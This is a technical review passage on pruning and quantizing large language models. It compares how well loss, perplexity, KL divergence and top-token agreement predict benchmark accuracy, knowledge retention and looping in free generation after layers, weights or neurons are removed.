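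Hinostroza and colleagues tested the measures in practice by using each one to prune 25% of Llama 3 8B. At each step they removed the lowest-scoring part, then recomputed the scores, because removing one layer can change how important another is. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, first with a separately pruned model for each benchmark and then with one pruned model for all of them.

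| Measure used to choose what to prune | Separate models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity across a layer | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Divergence from the original's output distribution | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% |

Accuracy has an advantage here because it is also used to judge which pruned model is best. Its lead also depended on the calibration data. With web text instead of benchmark questions, choosing by accuracy gave a single model that averaged only 50.2%, a drop of 15 points. That is nearly as large as the 18-point gap between choosing by accuracy and choosing by perplexity.

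Brief retraining after pruning removed most of the difference between choosing layers by accuracy and choosing them by cosine similarity. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, the retrained models scored 60.5 with accuracy and 59.6 with cosine similarity, and even removing layers at random gave competitive results. When half of the layers were removed, the gap remained after retraining, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy and 31.2 for cosine similarity.

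### Choosing layers by their effect on the output distribution

Two other methods from 2026 compare next-token distributions instead of counting correct answers or averaging loss. *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models* (Hu, Xu and Zhan, 2026) removes a layer and computes the cosine similarity between the original model's logits and the damaged model's. The method keeps only the largest logits, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise. The cosine score described earlier instead compares the input and output of a single layer.

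Hu and colleagues mainly compare their method with SLEB, which repeatedly removes the layer whose removal raises the loss least. Both methods chose layers using Wikipedia text. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B without the extra correction that Hu and colleagues normally add, so it isolates the effect of the measure.

| Layers removed | Wikipedia: SLEB | Wikipedia: logits | Web text: SLEB | Web text: logits |
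|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.95 | 6.79 | 9.34 | 9.13 |
| 30% | 13.82 | 13.94 | 17.42 | 16.12 |
| 50% | 106.2 | 72.65 | 85.96 | 59.51 |

Results for the 13B model were closer, but the logit measure was still at least slightly better on web text at every level. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that loss on one set of actual tokens can overfit that set. However, they also tuned the number of logits to keep using perplexity on extra text, which could explain part of the gain. They acknowledge that even the full method improved performance on benchmark questions much less than it improved perplexity.

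*Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) scores layers without removing them one at a time. The method attaches a copy of the model's output head to every layer to get a next-token distribution before and after each one. It then measures how each layer changes the entropy of the answer on 1,024 multiple-choice science questions. One version of the score counts how often a layer lowers the entropy, and another averages the size of the change.

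After removing 8 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, they report an average accuracy of 60.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for SLEB. BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, accounts for 3.2 points of that difference. Their model scored 64.3% on it and SLEB's scored 42.1%, but a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%. In Mistral 7B, their BoolQ score of 77.8% does show real ability, but SLEB's model had a higher average on the other six benchmarks, 62.4% against 61.2%.

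*ReCal* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prune by KL divergence. Let D be the KL divergence summed over all tokens of a response, averaged over responses sampled from the original model. For any set of responses, such as all correct answers to a question, the pruned model's probability of producing one is at most √(D/2) lower than the original's. If the original is right 80% of the time and D is 0.02 nats, the pruned model is right at least 70% of the time. The guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, D reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, and the bound then allows any drop in accuracy. *ReCal* also cautions that a low divergence does not guarantee better results after retraining.

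### Does loss rank neurons badly because it uses one token?

In *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) argue that loss is a poor basis for importance scores because it uses only the probability of the actual next token. They say that pruning by loss protects that prediction but neglects the rest of the distribution.

Their criticism concerns a shortcut for scoring many neurons at once. Removing each neuron separately would take far too long, so engineers estimate the effect from the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation h:

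importance = | slope × h |

Zhu and colleagues keep this formula but replace the loss with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which depends on every token's probability. KL divergence from the original model would not work in this formula, because it is at its minimum before any pruning. Its slope there is zero, so every neuron would get a score of zero.

The one-token criticism is weaker than it sounds, since the alternatives at one position are the actual tokens at others, and Zhu and colleagues averaged their scores over 43,128 passages. There is also a mathematical reply. If removing a neuron changes −ln p(w) by a small amount d(w) for each token w, then

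KL divergence ≈ ½ Σ P(w) d(w)²

On text that follows the original model's probabilities, the average squared change in loss is therefore about twice the KL divergence, even though the loss at each position is measured on only one token. The scores use absolute values instead of squares, but absolute values also keep increases and decreases in loss from cancelling out.

A distribution can change without its entropy changing. In the A/B/C/D example, swapping the probabilities of A and C halves top-1 accuracy and gives a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, but the entropy stays at 1.28 nats. Entropy neurons should score highly when damage is measured by the change in entropy, although removing them rarely changes the top token.

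Zhu and colleagues compared the criteria on LLaMA-2 7B without any retraining:

| Measure | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks, 20% pruned | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Average of ten benchmarks, 30% pruned | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original's distribution, 20% pruned | 0.241 | 0.243 |
| Distance from the original's distribution, 30% pruned | 0.353 | 0.362 |

(The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.)

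Entropy did better on eight of the ten benchmarks at both pruning levels, so the gain may well be real, but it is only half a point and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. The pruned model's distribution was less than 1% closer to the original's at the lighter level and about 2.5% closer at the heavier one, which is less than one would expect if the entropy criterion worked by preserving the whole distribution. A third check, which counts how many of the original's 15 most probable tokens survive, also slightly favours entropy. However, it shows more overlap after heavier pruning than after lighter pruning, which is hard to believe.

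The pruned LLaMA-2 7B scored 59.0% in the paper, higher than the original's 58.3%. That comparison cannot support the explanation, because Zhu and colleagues had trained the pruned model on instructions and the original had no such training. The extra training added 5.9 points, over ten times as much as switching from loss to entropy.

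## Does either measure predict what a damaged model can still do?

Loss predicts large drops in ability fairly well and small ones poorly. There is less evidence on top-k accuracy, but it points the same way. Researchers test what a damaged model can do in three settings, and a model can do well in one and badly in another:

- On fixed text, the model predicts each token of something already written. Top-k accuracy and loss both come from this setting.
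- On many benchmarks, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few wrong ones.
- In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, so one changed token alters everything after it.

Felicio describes a similar chain in compressed models. Compression shifts the next-token distribution, which changes some of the top tokens, and the new tokens may lead to different answers. Single-position measurements under teacher forcing measure the first two steps but not the third.

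### Removing layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of loss and benchmark scores diverging. Gromov's team looked for a block of consecutive layers that barely changed the direction of the vectors passing through it, and deleted it. They then "healed" the model with a little further training.

According to Zyphra, an AI company, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and BoolQ, stayed about the same until roughly 40% of the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly. Accuracy held up almost as long without healing, so healing doesn't explain why it stayed flat. The loss on web text showed no such abrupt change. The healed model's loss stayed near its original value even with 80% of the layers removed, according to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for physics and AI.

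Someone watching only that loss would have missed the collapse on the benchmarks. But healing retrains the model to predict the next token, which directly lowers the loss. The smooth curve reflects both damage and repair, so it doesn't show that loss would rise as gently after an ablation without retraining.

Later work supports the idea that models underuse their deeper layers, with qualifications. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers and measured the effect on all later ones. Layers in the second half of a model depended very little on one another, though nearly all layers still seemed to matter for predicting the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, but reported that its measures of depth were somewhat unstable.

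Deleted layers can matter even when a benchmark score stays flat. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, described earlier, Qwen3-8B solved at most 15% of a set of competition maths problems after losing two layers. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but writing long solutions seems to require layers that answering multiple-choice questions does not.

### How gradual damage can cause a sudden fall

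A multiple-choice score can drop suddenly even if the damage builds up steadily. The model gets a question right as long as it ranks the right answer first, however small the margin, so the score doesn't change until another answer ranks higher.

Suppose every question has two options and, before any layers are removed, the right option's log-probability is higher than the wrong one's by 4 on average. Each layer removed shrinks this average gap by the same amount. The gaps on individual questions are normally distributed around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

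| Average lead | Questions answered correctly | Loss on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.34 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.72 |

Accuracy falls by 2 points over the first three-quarters of the damage and by 48 points over the last quarter. The loss, measured only on the choice between the two options, rises at every step.

Top-1 accuracy on ordinary text has the same kind of threshold at every position, but it usually falls more gradually because some tokens have a large lead and others almost none, so they fail at different levels of damage. A benchmark score drops sharply when many of the questions have similar leads.

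This could explain the results for Llama-2-70B, but so could the removal of a layer that the rest of the model relied on, as with the super weights described earlier. Plotting the average lead against the number of layers removed would help distinguish the two explanations. If the lead shrinks smoothly while accuracy collapses, the threshold is the cause. When Dutta and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 13B, answers began to flip from the start while accuracy hardly moved, which fits the threshold explanation.

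### Skills lost at nearly the same perplexity

By 2023, compression researchers reported that they could delete 50% to 60% of a model's weights, or store the weights in 3 or 4 bits, with a negligible change in perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2024) re-examined these claims in *Compressing LLMs* using LLM-KICK, a collection of tests of language understanding, reasoning, text generation, and finding or summarising information in a prompt. They showed that compressed models can lose abilities even when their perplexity barely changes.

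Jaiswal and colleagues argue that perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and doesn't capture qualities such as factual knowledge or coherence. They add that it misses subtle differences between compressed models because the models all come from the same original. A simpler reason perplexity can miss lost knowledge is that facts take up few tokens, so forgetting them barely changes the average loss.

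More recent work also finds that knowledge is fragile. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, removed half the weights of Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT and asked it factual questions without giving it any text to consult. They scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap. These are the results when the calibration text, which the pruning method uses to decide which weights to remove, was in the same language as the questions:

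| Language | Perplexity | Rise in loss | F1 on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.7 → 13.6 | 0.24 nats | 27.0 → 10.3 |
| English | 10.2 → 14.9 | 0.38 nats | 38.6 → 22.4 |

The loss rose less in German than in English, but the German score fell by 62% and the English score by 42%. Perplexity showed damage in both languages but was a poor indicator of which had lost more knowledge.

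Damage seems to affect obscure knowledge most. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compares scores on C-Eval, which covers broad academic subjects, and RoleEval, which tests more obscure knowledge about particular roles. In most cases, pruned models kept less of their RoleEval score than of their C-Eval score, while the gap for quantized models was modest.

The same paper shows that a score for generated text can also hide damage. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, the pruned models' written answers still resembled the reference answers fairly well, but the models had become worse at picking the true answer from a list. Resemblance is a weak test of truth, since a false answer can use most of the same words as the reference.

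The damage also varies between tasks. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, tested pruned models on 24 datasets. A 7-billion-parameter OPT model pruned with Wanda could score 77.4% or 55.1% at judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews, depending on the calibration text. Its average accuracy on a set of science questions stayed between 89.8% and 91.3% across nine calibration sets, so no single loss figure could predict both results.

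Loss can be more informative when it covers only the tokens that matter, as in the LongEval experiment described earlier.

### The lowest perplexity and the best answers

Kurz and colleagues mainly studied which language to use for calibration when pruning a multilingual model. They pruned half the weights of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B with Wanda and SparseGPT, using calibration text in seven languages, and tested the pruned models in several languages.

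Calibrating in the language of the test always gave the lowest perplexity in that language. It gave the best benchmark score in only 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8% for Aya 23. The most striking failure was Llama 3 pruned with SparseGPT and tested in Chinese on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question:

| Calibration language | Chinese perplexity | Chinese Belebele score |
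|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22.3 | 27.7% |
| Russian | 32.3 | 45.4% |
| English | 32.4 | 33.1% |
| German | 33.3 | 43.6% |
| Spanish | 33.5 | 41.7% |

The model with by far the lowest perplexity scored close to chance. The models calibrated on Russian and English had almost the same perplexity, but their scores differed by 12 points.

The original model scored only 32.9% on Belebele in Chinese and 42.1% in English, lower than many of the pruned models. The scores may therefore depend partly on something other than reading ability, such as how well the prompt suits the model.

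Perplexity was still a better guide than chance, although the model with the lowest perplexity was often not the best one. A random choice among the seven calibration languages would be best about 14% of the time, and the language with the lowest perplexity was best far more often than that. In head-to-head comparisons, calibrating in the test language beat calibrating in another language 66.8% of the time.

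Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibration in the target language preserves features specific to that language, but not the features that models use for knowledge and reasoning across languages. The calibration text and the perplexity test also came from the same collection of web pages, which favoured good perplexity scores. Pruning can fit a model to that kind of text without preserving the abilities it needs for a reading test.

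### Heavily and lightly damaged models

Nikolić and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether these measures predict ability. They tested 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They measured each copy on Wikipedia text and on benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, tool use and instruction following, then averaged the benchmark scores.

Few studies, if any, seem to have tested next-token top-k accuracy directly as a predictor of ability. The nearest measure here is top-1 agreement, the share of positions where the damaged copy and the original have the same top token (one minus the flip rate). It measures closeness to the original rather than correctness on the text. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average benchmark score. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1 for the first two measures and close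 to 1 for the third.

| Measure | Qwen: all 28 | Qwen: 17 closest to the original | Devstral: all 41 | Devstral: 16 closest to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Perplexity relative to the original | −0.68 | 0.09 | −0.87 | −0.25 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

All three measures predicted what the copies could still do well across the full range of damage, but failed among the copies closest to the original. (Ranking copies by relative perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by the rise in loss.) Among the more damaged copies alone, KL divergence had a correlation of −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. It made almost no difference whether a measure was based on the top token or on probabilities.

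Even among the damaged copies, the prediction didn't work for some skills. For Qwen, the correlation was −0.87 on one programming benchmark but only −0.25 on tool use and −0.07 on following instructions.

The failure near the original is partly a result of the analysis, because Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation below it was not statistically significant. They therefore repeated the test on copies that kept at least 99% of the original's benchmark score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But that selection leaves only small differences in score to predict, which also weakens any correlation. When they included copies that had lost up to 2.5% of the score, the correlations were −0.55 and −0.47. The samples are also small, and with 17 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as strong as about 0.5 in either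 direction. The data show that these measures are unreliable for choosing between lightly damaged models, though they may still carry some information.

A simple formula helps explain the pattern. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, the damaged model's result differs from the original's on V of them, and a fraction f of those changes are improvements. Then

new score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N

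If 100 of 1,000 results change and only 40% of the changes are improvements, the score falls by 2 points. Among the Qwen copies closest to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with how many results changed (V) but only −0.14 with the share of changes that were improvements (f), so it failed to rank these copies. Across all the copies, its correlation with f was −0.70, because heavy damage mostly makes results worse.

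KL divergence was no better at predicting success on individual problems. Nikolić and colleagues compared one Qwen copy with each of five others on programming problems that only one of the pair solved. The copy with the lower divergence on a problem solved it only 42% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Text the model writes itself

Even a 1% flip rate would change most 100-token answers if flips were independent. In Felicio's speculative decoding experiments, however, disagreements between models tended to cluster, so more answers should stay unchanged than if flips were independent.

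A changed answer can still be correct. Felicio gives an example using two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats from the original model, and their flip rates were nearly the same.

| Pruning method | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | −33.3 points |
| Wanda | +4.8 points |

At the typical ratio for these problems, a divergence of 0.10 nats implies that about 7% of top tokens changed. Most of the Wanda model's solutions must then have differed from the original's in several places, yet more of them were right. Felicio mentions the comparison in one sentence and doesn't explain the difference. The magnitude-pruned model may have changed more of the tokens that determine a calculation's result, while the Wanda model mostly changed the wording. Loss on correct worked solutions might have separated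 the two models because, unlike KL divergence and the flip rate, it depends on which tokens are right.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest that compounding errors matter more in mathematics than in programming. A wrong digit spoils every later step of a calculation, but many programs can do the same job. Their results only partly support this. Among the Qwen copies closest to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of −0.51 with scores on visual maths problems when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The correlation was 0.11 on GSM8K, which has ordinary text problems, and about the same for programming.

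Free generation can also fail in a way that benchmark accuracy hides. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They removed between 5% and 35% of the MLP neurons in every layer, starting with those that were least active on the model's own speciality compared with dialogue and general questions. The models then wrote their answers by greedy decoding, and the researchers counted how many answers ended in an endless loop. These are the results for the two models with 7 billion parameters:

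| Neurons removed | Maths: correct | Maths: loops | Code: correct | Code: loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.5% | 85.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 79.3% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 27.5% | 65.9% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 99.7% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 99.6% | 43.3% | 13.0% |

Siam and colleagues see a threshold at 15% to 20% of neurons ablated, beyond which accuracy falls faster and loops become much more common. The data fit this only roughly, since the larger maths model had its steepest fall between 25% and 30%, and a smaller coding model lost 15 points after the first 5% of neurons were ablated. The results also come from single runs, and the coding test has only 164 problems.

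With 30% of its neurons removed, the maths model got stuck in a loop on nearly every problem but still solved more than two-thirds of them. It usually wrote the correct answer first and then kept repeating itself. Those answers were scored as correct, so accuracy did not reflect the repetition a user would have seen.

This fault would barely change loss or top-k accuracy on fixed text, because the end-of-message marker appears only once per answer. Suppose a correct solution has 300 tokens and pruning cuts the marker's probability from 0.99 to 0.001. If nothing else changes, the average loss rises by 0.023 nats and top-1 accuracy falls by a third of a percentage point. A custom stopping rule would fix many of these loops, and so would retraining. In the most heavily pruned maths model, retraining reduced the rate of looping from 99.6% to 18.1% and raised accuracy from 57.9% to 73.8%.

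The choice of neurons mattered more than their number. When Siam and colleagues instead removed the neurons most specific to a model's speciality, its accuracy on that speciality collapsed completely at around 10% removal. Its dialogue and answers to general questions stayed relatively close to the original model's, so a test on ordinary conversation could have missed the damage.
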